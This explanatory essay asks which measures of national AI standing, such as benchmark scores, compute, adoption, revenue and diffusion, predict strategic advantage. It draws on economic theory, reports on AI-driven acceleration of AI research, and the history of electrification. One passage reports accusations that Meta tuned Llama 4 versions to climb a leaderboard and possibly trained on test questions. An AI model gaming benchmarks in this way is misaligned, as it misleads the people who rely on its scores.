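# Which measures of national AI standing predict strategic advantage

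## The five measures, and what it means to predict advantage

National AI standing is how a country compares with others in building and using artificial intelligence. Governments, banks and research institutes publish comparisons, mostly between the United States and China. Most of these comparisons use some mix of five measures: the test scores of a country's best models, the computing power it has available, the share of its firms that use AI, the revenue of its AI companies, and the spread of AI through its whole economy. The choice of measure matters for policy because a government that watches model scores will tend to fund laboratories and restrict chip exports, while one that watches adoption will tend to pay for training and help for small firms.

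In 2026 the measures point to different leaders. The United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, according to Dan Wang's *America and China* (Hoover Institution, November 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure excludes state-run funds that had put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms by 2023. The American lead in model scores was only 2.7% in March 2026. It is unclear which country leads in adoption. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Richard Gray and Michael Gary compare three surveys. China led in one, the two countries were about level in another, and the United States led in the third.

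### What each measure counts

The *benchmark frontier* is the score of a country's best model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or comparisons for scoring AI models. Developers publish scores for their own models, and outside groups also run tests. Stanford HAI compares countries using Arena, a public website where people vote on competing models' answers and a formula modelled on chess ratings turns the votes into points. Analysts express the frontier gap, the distance between two countries' best models, in points or months. Chinese language models have lagged American ones by seven months on average, according to figures from the research company Epoch AI cited in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The comparison includes only each country's best model, regardless of how many people can use or afford it.

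*Compute stock* is the total AI computing capacity that a country owns, hosts or can use, and the total depends on which of these is counted. For example, Google plans to invest $6.4 billion in cloud infrastructure in Germany. An American company will own that capacity, Germany will host it, and customers in a third country may rent it. Analysts estimate the stock from chip sales or the power supply of data centres, and some simply count data centres. According to a Stanford HAI figure reported by the trade publication MeriTalk, the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a small server hall and a giant training campus each count as one.

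*Enterprise adoption* is the share of firms that report using AI, as measured by surveys from consultancies and statistical agencies. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. This measure counts a firm with one chatbot in its marketing office the same as a firm that has reorganised its whole production. It doesn't measure intensity of use, which is how much firms use a technology once they have it. In the same survey, for nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents reported scaled-up use of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

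*Revenue* is what a country's AI companies earn. Epoch AI collects estimates from company statements and press reports, and Stanford HAI warns that they show direction better than exact size. The estimates for early 2026 were about $25 billion a year for OpenAI, $19 billion for Anthropic and $53 million for the Chinese developer Z.ai. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that revenue is the best metric of AI deployment, since people pay for what they find useful. This is a reasonable argument, but revenue is counted in the seller's country, and the buyer who benefits may be in another. Most of China's leading models are also free to download, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes, so much of their use brings in no revenue.

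*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a country's economy. It is the broadest of the five measures and the least settled, because nobody counts it directly. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimates the share of working-age people who use AI. Its estimates put the United States 24th in the world in late 2025, at 28.3%, and Singapore second, at about 61%. They include someone who asks a chatbot for recipes but not a camera system that inspects welds in a factory.

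Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, approaches diffusion through the conditions that make it possible. He distinguishes innovation capacity, a state's ability to produce new-to-the-world advances, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt them across productive processes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) uses the same terms. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding cited evidence of diffusion capacity such as cloud adoption, the number of universities able to train competent AI engineers, and joint research between universities and firms.

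### General-purpose technology and total factor productivity

Diffusion gets this much attention because AI seems to be a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses across the economy and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved a little fuel, but the large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, and after enough people had learned to do this work. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, puts AI in this class because of the variety and range of its uses. If that is right, most of the benefit will appear in industries that buy AI, and the country that invents it may not get the largest share.

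Economists usually look for the benefit in total factor productivity, which is output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. They calculate it as a remainder:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − α × growth in capital − (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, the stock of machines and buildings by 4%, and hours worked by 1%. If α is one third, capital accounts for 1.33 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.67, which leaves 1 point for total factor productivity. That point should include the effects of better technology, along with those of better management, luck and any errors in the other figures.

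The formula also shows why a data-centre boom is weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. Construction raises output, and the finished buildings add to the capital stock, but total factor productivity goes up only if firms then get more out of the same people and equipment. The knowledge behind such gains can come from other countries. Ding cited an estimate that 93% of the increase in total factor productivity in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

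### Three outcomes that go by one name

"Strategic advantage" means a lasting lead over rival states, but writers on AI use the phrase for at least three kinds of lead. A measure that predicts one kind may be useless for the others.

A productivity lead takes the longest to appear. A state that has one uses new technology better than its rivals and so grows faster for long enough to change the balance of wealth between them. Ding told the senators that this is the outcome he has in mind, but that measures of innovation might rightly come first for prestige, control of supply chains and military power.

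Military power can follow the frontier more closely. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities the best human experts had missed. The bank thought this ability could widen gaps between states overnight. A few hundred skilled operators might be enough to use such a model, however little the rest of the economy used AI. But wide adoption matters for some military purposes. Ding pointed out that an armed force can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its branches.

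The third outcome is control over inputs that others need. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the chip bans were. China has a similar hold over critical minerals, and JPMorganChase thought this had made Washington reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes. The five measures are poorly suited to predicting this outcome. None of them covers minerals, and compute stock counts the chips a country has regardless of who can make more, so a country could have a large stock of imported chips and no leverage over others.

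Whichever outcome a writer means by strategic advantage, it has to last. A seven-month lead in models becomes a strategic advantage only if the leader does something in that time that its rival cannot later copy or undo.

### Describing a position and predicting from it

An accurate measure of a country's current standing can still be a poor predictor of its future advantage. The simplest reason is that rivals can catch up on some leads by reading the published research, hiring the researchers, and training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). In 2023, Ding and two co-authors wrote that China trailed its competitors in large language models by "years, not months". By February 2025, according to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek's R1 model trailed the best American model by five Arena points, or 0.4%.

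Measures of diffusion also go out of date. In the same testimony, Ding relied on sources from 2019 and 2020 when he named industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. By 2024 China had about 2.03 million factory robots in operation and the United States about 394,000, according to CSIS. China also has far more factory workers, so a comparison per worker would favor it much less. Even so, the 2024 figures would have surprised anyone projecting from the earlier sources.

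Other leads hold up but bring no advantage, because the payoff depends on something the measure leaves out, such as trained staff or cheap electricity. Ding cited a study in which research spending and patenting, the usual signs of innovation, tracked later productivity less well than did activity that spreads information about new products and processes. JPMorganChase argues that a change in the capacity of China's electricity grid will shape the contest over models years before it shows up in a benchmark. The bank wants to replace snapshots with leading indicators such as grid capacity. That seems the right aim, though its own scorecard rests on qualitative judgement, so nobody has yet tested its indicators against outcomes.

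### Five conditions for saying that a measure predicts

The following conditions are meant to make it harder to look back at a country that rose, find something it was good at, and call that the predictor.

1. *The measure was observable before the outcome.* Benchmark scores and chip counts do well here, since they are available almost at once. Diffusion has more trouble. By the time a technology has reached most of an economy, part of the productivity gain has already arrived, and the "prediction" is close to being a description of the result. Historical studies carry a further risk, because a scholar can assemble from archives a figure that no minister could have seen at the time.

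2. *The claim names the outcome.* In the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, the argument is that deploying AI at scale is the real determinant of power. For productivity that is quite plausible. For cyber operations it is much less so. If the word "power" may mean either one, almost any later event will seem to bear the claim out.

3. *The measure adds information beyond a country's existing wealth.* Rich countries tend to stay rich, and they also buy more chips, fund more research and adopt new tools sooner. Stanford HAI reports a strong correlation between AI use and income per head. So the test has to look something like this: later growth = a + b × starting income + c × the measure + error. The measure earns its place only if c is clearly different from zero, preferably for countries that the analyst left out when fitting the equation. The informative cases are the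 ones off the trend line, such as Singapore, where more people use AI than its income would suggest, or the United States and Denmark, where fewer do.

4. *The measure is right in cases where rival measures are wrong.* Ding concedes that innovation and diffusion capacity often go together, and when they do, a correct forecast is no evidence for one over the other. Cases where they separate are worth much more. To find one, he split the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries published by a United Nations agency, into two groups. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on diffusion; the American averages were 11.9 and 26.9. The two groups therefore imply different futures for China, and one of them should turn out wrong. The difficulty is that great powers have competed over a new general-purpose technology only a handful of times, so even a perfect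 record would rest on very few cases.

5. *The measure is hard to inflate.* Once governments and investors reward a number, people have a reason to push it up. In 2025 critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of its Llama 4 model to climb a leaderboard, and of possibly training it on test questions, which the company disputed. Surveys of firms depend on managers who may not want to admit that they are behind. Even counts of people can mislead: China's large number of computer science graduates looked less impressive once Ding asked how many universities employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States.

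Compute is probably the hardest of the five measures to inflate because chips and power lines are physical, but states and companies have reasons to hide or misstate what they have. Miller observed that China gains from appearing to block American chips, because this pushes Chinese companies to buy domestic ones and persuades Washington that China can do without imports. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, described the general problem to Ostrovsky: "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

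## Four theories of how an AI lead becomes national advantage

A lead in AI makes a country richer or stronger only through some further mechanism, and writers on technology and power have proposed four. The leading country's companies may earn monopoly profits. Its whole economy may become more productive. It may control something that other states need. Or its lead may help it pull further ahead until nobody can catch up. All four could operate at once, but they predict different outcomes for a country that has the best models and uses them little.

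### Monopoly profits in a leading sector

A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry whose early dominance supposedly makes a country rich and powerful. The economic historian Walt Rostow used the idea in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) to explain how industrialisation begins. One or two industries, such as cotton textiles in Britain, grow very quickly and make their suppliers grow too. Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to great powers. He argued that the country that pioneers an industry has few competitors for a while, so its firms can charge well above cost, and the income pays for armed forces and further innovation. The advantage fades as other countries learn the technology.

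George Modelski and William Thompson tried to measure this in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). They tracked the great powers' shares of each period's leading industries and argued that a state dominated those industries before it gained political leadership. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the view, that great powers rise through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

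This theory implies that the revenue and market share of AI companies are the measures to watch, and that an AI lead will bring national wealth, which then pays for military power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $44 billion a year in early 2026, roughly 0.15% of an American economy of about $30 trillion. Another year of eightfold growth would raise their revenue to about $350 billion, a little over 1% of the economy.

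The theory's weakest step is from the industry's gains to the nation's. AI companies spend enormous sums on chips and power, so high revenue doesn't necessarily mean high profit. The theory also needs the seller to keep most of the value, but Todd thinks the price of AI is probably below its value to users, wherever they live, because free open-weight models compete so fiercely. Even a real monopoly may be too small to lift a whole economy. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) writes that Ding's main complaint is that the theory doesn't explain how innovation in a few industries turns into sustained growth everywhere else.

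### Diffusion through the whole economy

Ding's alternative builds on a 1995 paper about general-purpose technologies by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. They described a feedback loop between the makers of such a technology and the industries that use it. A better electric motor makes it worthwhile for toolmakers to redesign their tools, and better tools enlarge the market for motors, which pays for better motors. But neither group collects the full benefit its work brings the other, so both tend to invest too little. The gains depend on many separate firms making expensive changes without knowing whether the others will do the same.

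From this Ding derives a theory of how one great power overtakes another. It differs from the leading-sector theory on four points.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The advantage comes early, while the industry is new | The advantage comes late, often decades after the invention |
| Phase of advantage | The leader is ahead in innovation and profits from its monopoly | The leader is ahead in spreading the technology at home |
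| Breadth of growth | A few new industries account for most of it | Many industries contribute |
| Skills and institutions | Those that help firms dominate the new industry | Those that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect them to researchers |

Ding argues that if every major power can obtain a technology, one benefits more than the others mainly because it has more people who can adapt the technology to a dairy, a shipyard or an insurance office. Wellisz reports that Ding's advice for AI is therefore to train less-skilled workers as well as elite researchers, and not to expect any country to monopolise the technology. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that the United States is better placed than China by this standard.

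The theory explains the productivity lead that Ding described to the senators, so the relevant measures are adoption and skills. Its admirers sometimes give it a broader scope, but Ding told the think tank ECIPE in a 2025 podcast that his book does not claim to explain everything about why Britain became a great power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the corresponding case about AI itself in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Each stage can only move so fast. A hospital can't reorganise its wards every time a laboratory releases a model, and regulators move even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades. Fast progress at the frontier since the paper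 appeared does not refute them, because their claim concerns what happens after a model exists.

The theory is weakest on access, because a state can only spread a technology it can get. Machines, manuals and engineers crossed borders fairly freely in earlier industrial revolutions, but an American company can keep its best model on its own servers and refuse to sell it abroad. The skills argument might also weaken if AI agents can fit AI into a firm's systems, since a country short of engineers would then be held back less than it was with electric motors. It is too early to tell how much of this work agents will do, and firms would still have to decide to change.

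### Control of scarce inputs

A state can also gain from holding something that others cannot easily replace. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country that depends on trade with a larger neighbour will hesitate to offend it. In 2019, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea to "weaponised interdependence", in which a state at the centre of a global network, such as international payments, can cut others off from it. In AI, the hard-to-replace resources may include advanced chips, the machines that make them, electricity, and the minerals used in hardware. The advantage is leverage over rivals, and the relevant measures are compute stock and chip-making capacity.

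Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, turned this into a model of how two rival states compete. It is a diagram of causes and effects, which they hope to make into a simulation. They measure a country's national power in AI partly by its total compute, in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion calculations per second), and partly by how many frontier models it has, both in the newest generation and in earlier ones. They add a separate measure for independence:

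AI sovereignty = compute from the country's own sources ÷ total compute

Suppose one country has 10 zettaFLOPS of compute but controls only 2, while another has 4 and controls all of it. The first has more power today, but its sovereignty score is 0.2 and the second's is 1.0. If its suppliers cut it off, the first country would have half as much compute as the second. Clancy and Naugle compare this to air forces. A country that buys its fighters abroad may have a strong fleet and still depend on the seller. The score depends on what counts as the country's own compute. If a domestic data centre is full of imported chips, no foreign owner can shut it down, but the country still depends on foreign suppliers to replace the chips.

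In Clancy and Naugle's model, the scarcest input limits growth. Demand for AI creates a shortage of an input such as chips, which prompts investment, and new capacity arrives after a delay. A country may then have enough chips but lack the electricity or cooling water to run them. Because each input takes a different time to expand, growth follows an S-shaped curve and flattens. A rival can therefore concentrate on the input that takes longest to replace, using economic pressure, cyberattack or physical force. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones.

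The model can't show that compute brings national power, because it assumes this. It also leaves out improvements that let developers train good AI models on less hardware. This is a serious gap because a state that has lost access to chips will look for such improvements and try to make its own chips. Leverage may therefore be greatest before anyone uses it, and American export controls on chips are the main current test of this.

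### A lead that compounds

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the national version of the argument, developers in the leading country use their best models to do AI research. The next models arrive sooner and are better at research, so the following ones arrive sooner still. A rival that started a few months behind falls further behind with each round, until the leader can do things in science, industry and war that nobody else can match. The measures to watch would be the frontier gap and compute, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

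For decades this was mostly a thought experiment. The best evidence that something like it has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen of its employees.

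Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their central estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The researchers guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

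Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. Anthropic evidently thinks that competitors could use what it knows, which is relevant to national advantage.

Why a doubling is a large effect becomes clearer from some arithmetic in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from this:

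AI capabilities = training compute × compute multipliers

Compute multipliers are better algorithms and designs, which get more out of the same chips. If training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers have to do all the accelerating, and Cotra estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding them takes researchers and also chips for experiments. If the two matter equally,

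rate of finding multipliers ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, searching for better algorithms twice as fast takes four times the research labour, and three times as fast takes nine. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff had informally reported. By the same square-root relationship, a tenfold increase in research labour makes the search only about three times as fast. The lead compounds only if AI's help grows faster than good ideas get harder to find. An extrapolation that Cotra herself calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year.

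A second body of evidence comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts unseen text before it gets any further training, and perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same body of the company's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

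A better score on this test doesn't translate directly into a more capable model. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that loss does not depend on that stage at all. The sharp change in OpenAI's loss data also does not appear in two capability indexes. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss data show that OpenAI has become much better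 at one part of its work, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement than the Anthropic assessment is.

### Bottlenecks and fast followers

Several critics think the acceleration is real but has more ordinary causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, observes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. A model internally named Spud then appeared at about the time the line bends. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, the company fixed a problem, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it already had, which would produce a single steep drop without compounding.

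A similar objection applies to Anthropic. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that this jump was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025, so perhaps it got large-scale reinforcement learning to work a year after its competitor did. METR's own estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, which fits this reading. METR also offers other explanations, such as that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

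Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helps but gives it less of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training. Tadepalli is concerned with the compute used for research, which a company would naturally expand once each researcher could run more experiments. He uses the following relation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

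By this estimate, doubling research labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. After accounting for the likely growth in research compute, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. If the estimate is right, national comparisons should give more weight to compute stock and less to a small lead in models, because a country can't exploit many automated researchers without the chips to test their ideas.

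*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore has little besides METR's judgment on whether bottlenecks will prevent further acceleration, which is the question that matters most for compounding.

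The leader may also decide to slow down, and its lead stops compounding during a pause that rivals do not join. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September 2026 to "slow the pace". Pachocki published his data partly to support common limits, which each laboratory would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

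DeepSeek is a fast follower. When it released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Even if a follower's lag stays constant, the gap in capability grows when the frontier speeds up. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 7 points. If the frontier speeds up to 28 points a year, the same lag leaves the follower 14 points behind, and it would have to halve its lag to keep the gap at 7 points.

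Followers have kept up partly by learning from models that anyone can use. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that AI companies have stronger models they have not released, and that the acceleration is visible only when those models are counted. If the leaders start doing most of their research with models that outsiders can't query, copying gets harder, and the gap between released models would understate their actual lead. But METR's finding is about one company. For the benefit to be national, the company's government or domestic customers must also get something from the faster research that foreigners don't, and companies generally want to sell to foreigners too.

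### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on these disagreements. The formula below is a cruder version of the one the economist Daron Acemoglu used in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

gain in output = share of the economy's tasks that AI can do × share of those tasks where firms use it × cost saving

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. Country A has better AI models, and country B uses its weaker ones more widely. All the numbers in this example are invented.

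| | Tasks AI can do | Use in those tasks | Cost saving | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Country B | 20% | 25% | 25% | 1.25% |
| Country A after its lead compounds | 50% | 10% | 60% | 3.0% |

In the first two rows, diffusion matters more than model quality. B gets about twice as much benefit as A from worse models, so a ranking by benchmark scores would put the wrong country first. In the last row, A's models can do half the tasks in the economy and save 60% on each, which puts A far ahead even though its firms are no more eager to use AI than before.

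A's lead depends on the assumption that B's models don't improve. B uses AI in 2.5 times as large a share of the possible tasks, so A comes out ahead only if its models are worth more than 2.5 times as much where firms use them. That worth, the first column times the third, starts at 6% for A and 5% for B, a ratio of 1.2. After compounding, it is 30% for A and still 5% for B, a ratio of 6. But if B follows at a distance, with models that can do 30% of tasks and save 40%, its gain is 30% × 25% × 40% = 3.0%, the same as A's. The fast-follower question is whether B can raise the worth of its models from 5% to 12% while A goes from 6% to 30%.

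The table also holds A's use at 10%, which could be too high or too low. More firms might adopt AI as models improve, and at 25% use, A's gain would be 7.5%. But firms might be slow to hand over the newly possible tasks, such as signing off a bridge design. If average use fell to 4%, A's gain would be 1.2%, and B would be ahead again without having improved.

Monopoly profits can also change which country gains more. Suppose B's firms rent A's original models and save 30% on each task instead of 25%. B's gain before fees is 1.5% of its output. If A's companies charge 30% of the saving, B pays A 0.45% and keeps 1.05%. A adds the 0.45% to its own 0.6% gain, for the same total of 1.05%. A gains more at any higher fee, and B gains more if competition from open-weight models keeps the fee below 30%.

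Finally, without changing its own economy, A could restrict B's supply of chips. If the shortage cut B's use of its own models from 25% to 10% of the possible tasks, B's gain would fall from 1.25% to 0.5%, just below A's original 0.6%.

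## Steam, machine tools and electricity: Britain, Germany and the United States

The productivity lead among the great powers has changed hands twice since the middle of the eighteenth century. Britain gained it during the first industrial revolution and lost it to the United States around 1900, during the second. Ding's book uses both cases to compare his diffusion theory with the leading-sector theory. The cases also allow a simpler comparison between what each indicator of the day would have predicted and what happened. Scientific prizes and shares of the newest industries mostly pointed to Germany as the country that would overtake Britain. The amount of machinery and electricity in use pointed correctly to the United States, although electricity had little to do with the American lead.

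### Cotton, iron and steam in Britain

By the 1830s cotton goods made up nearly half of Britain's exports, and British mills dominated the world's fastest-growing industry. Ding puts more weight on iron machinery than on cotton. In 1784 Henry Cort patented a way of making good wrought iron with coal instead of charcoal. Over the next few decades engineers used the cheaper metal for looms, pumps, presses, ploughs and the tools that made other machines. Britain's productivity growth sped up only in the nineteenth century, well after cotton's fastest growth. That timing fits a slow spread of machinery better than a monopoly in textiles.

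France trained better elite engineers at the time, but Britain had more ordinary mechanics. Ding attributes Britain's lead to these mechanics and to bodies such as the mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people. The institutes are a weak part of the case, since most opened in the 1820s or later, when Britain was already ahead.

The steam engine mattered less to Britain's rise than its reputation suggests. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830 and made its largest contribution after 1850. Steam probably helped Britain stay ahead. Ding doesn't try to settle whether coal, empire or high wages mattered more than technology.

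### Picking a winner between 1870 and 1914

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in the United States in 1870 was about 77% of Britain's, and in Germany about 58%. The United States passed Britain soon after 1900 and was 8% ahead by 1913, when Germany had reached 74% of the British level.

The British public worried about competition from Germany before competition from the United States. Ernest Williams's widely read *Made in Germany* (1896) described German goods displacing British ones in the shops, and Fred McKenzie's *The American Invaders* followed about six years later. Williams had good reason for concern. An English student, William Perkin, had discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German companies such as BASF, Bayer and Hoechst hired university chemists by the dozen and took over the trade.

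| Indicator | What it showed | Country it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dyes, 1913 | Germany made over 85% of the world total | Germany |
| Electrical exports, around 1913 | Germany had about half | Germany |
| Chemistry Nobel prizes, 1901–1914 | Five German winners, two British, one American | Germany |
| Steel output, 1880 | Britain slightly ahead of the United States, Germany well behind | Britain |
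| Steel output, 1913 | The United States made more than Britain and Germany together | United States |
| Machine intensity (machinery per worker), 1907 | The American figure was over twice the British and German ones | United States |
| Electricity output per head, 1912 | The American figure was more than double Germany's | United States |

Steel makes the theories harder to tell apart, because it is on every list of leading sectors and the United States became the largest producer in 1886. Germany passed Britain in 1893. A defender of the leading-sector theory can fairly say that steel correctly pointed to the United States from the late 1880s on, and that the United States also led in cars by 1913. Ding's case against the theory therefore has to rest mainly on dyes and electrical goods.

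The larger problem with the table is its dates. Only the 1880 steel figure comes from before the United States passed Britain, and it favoured Britain. The other figures show the outcome. Nobody could have compared machine intensity in time, because Britain did not take its first census of production until 1907.

Engineering education is a better candidate for a measure that could have predicted the outcome in advance. According to the historian David Noble, American engineering colleges had about 100 graduates a year in 1870 and about 4,300 by the First World War, so an observer in the 1890s could have seen the growth. But Germany's technical universities were also expanding, and foreigners admired them more than the American colleges. To favor the United States, the observer would have needed Ding's distinction between training a few outstanding chemists and training many competent engineers,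 and probably few people in 1890 would have preferred the second.

Germany's lead in chemicals did give it an advantage during the First World War. When the war cut off German dyes, British and American textile makers ran short. The same industry had just learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which allowed Germany to keep producing explosives after the British blockade stopped its imports of Chilean nitrate. Dye production was a poor guide to productivity but a fairly good guide to a country's control over inputs and its endurance in war.

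### From line shafts to motors

The timing of the American success doesn't fit electricity as its cause, even though the United States generated far more electricity per head than its rivals. The way factories used electricity explains the mismatch.

Zénobe Gramme, a Belgian engineer in Paris, presented the first practical industrial dynamo in 1871. Factories then ran on one central steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts whether or not this suited the work,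 and if a shaft broke, a whole room stopped.

American factories began to drive machinery with electric motors in about 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Electricity was a convenient way to bring in power from a distant river, but it usually cost a large plant more than running a good steam engine. *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth 1993) explains that because motors could hardly compete with steam on energy costs, people looked for other reasons to adopt them and hoped for a revival of small craft workshops. The benefit did come from something other than lower energy costs, but it went largely to big factories.

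The next step was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft serving one group of machines. General Electric did this at its own plant in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting divided among some 40 shops. Each shop could now start and stop separately, and managers could put related machines close together. The plants that switched typically used 20 to 25% less coal. Fuel made up at most about 3% of the cost of a finished product, so even the largest of these savings cut total costs by less than 1%.

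Unit drive gave each machine its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. A motor shared by a group of machines has to cover only the group's average demand, since the machines rarely all run hard at once, but a motor for one machine has to cover that machine's maximum. Unit drive could therefore need five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive.

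The benefits came from the layout of the factory. With no shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. Cranes could move freely overhead, and there was room for proper lighting. Workers could adjust a machine's speed without shifting a belt, and the firm could add a new wing without rehanging the shafts in the old one. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, told a technical meeting that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a motor manufacturer, so his figures may be too high, but they are many times larger than any saving on coal.

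Devine's tables show how long the payoff took. In the last two columns, 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

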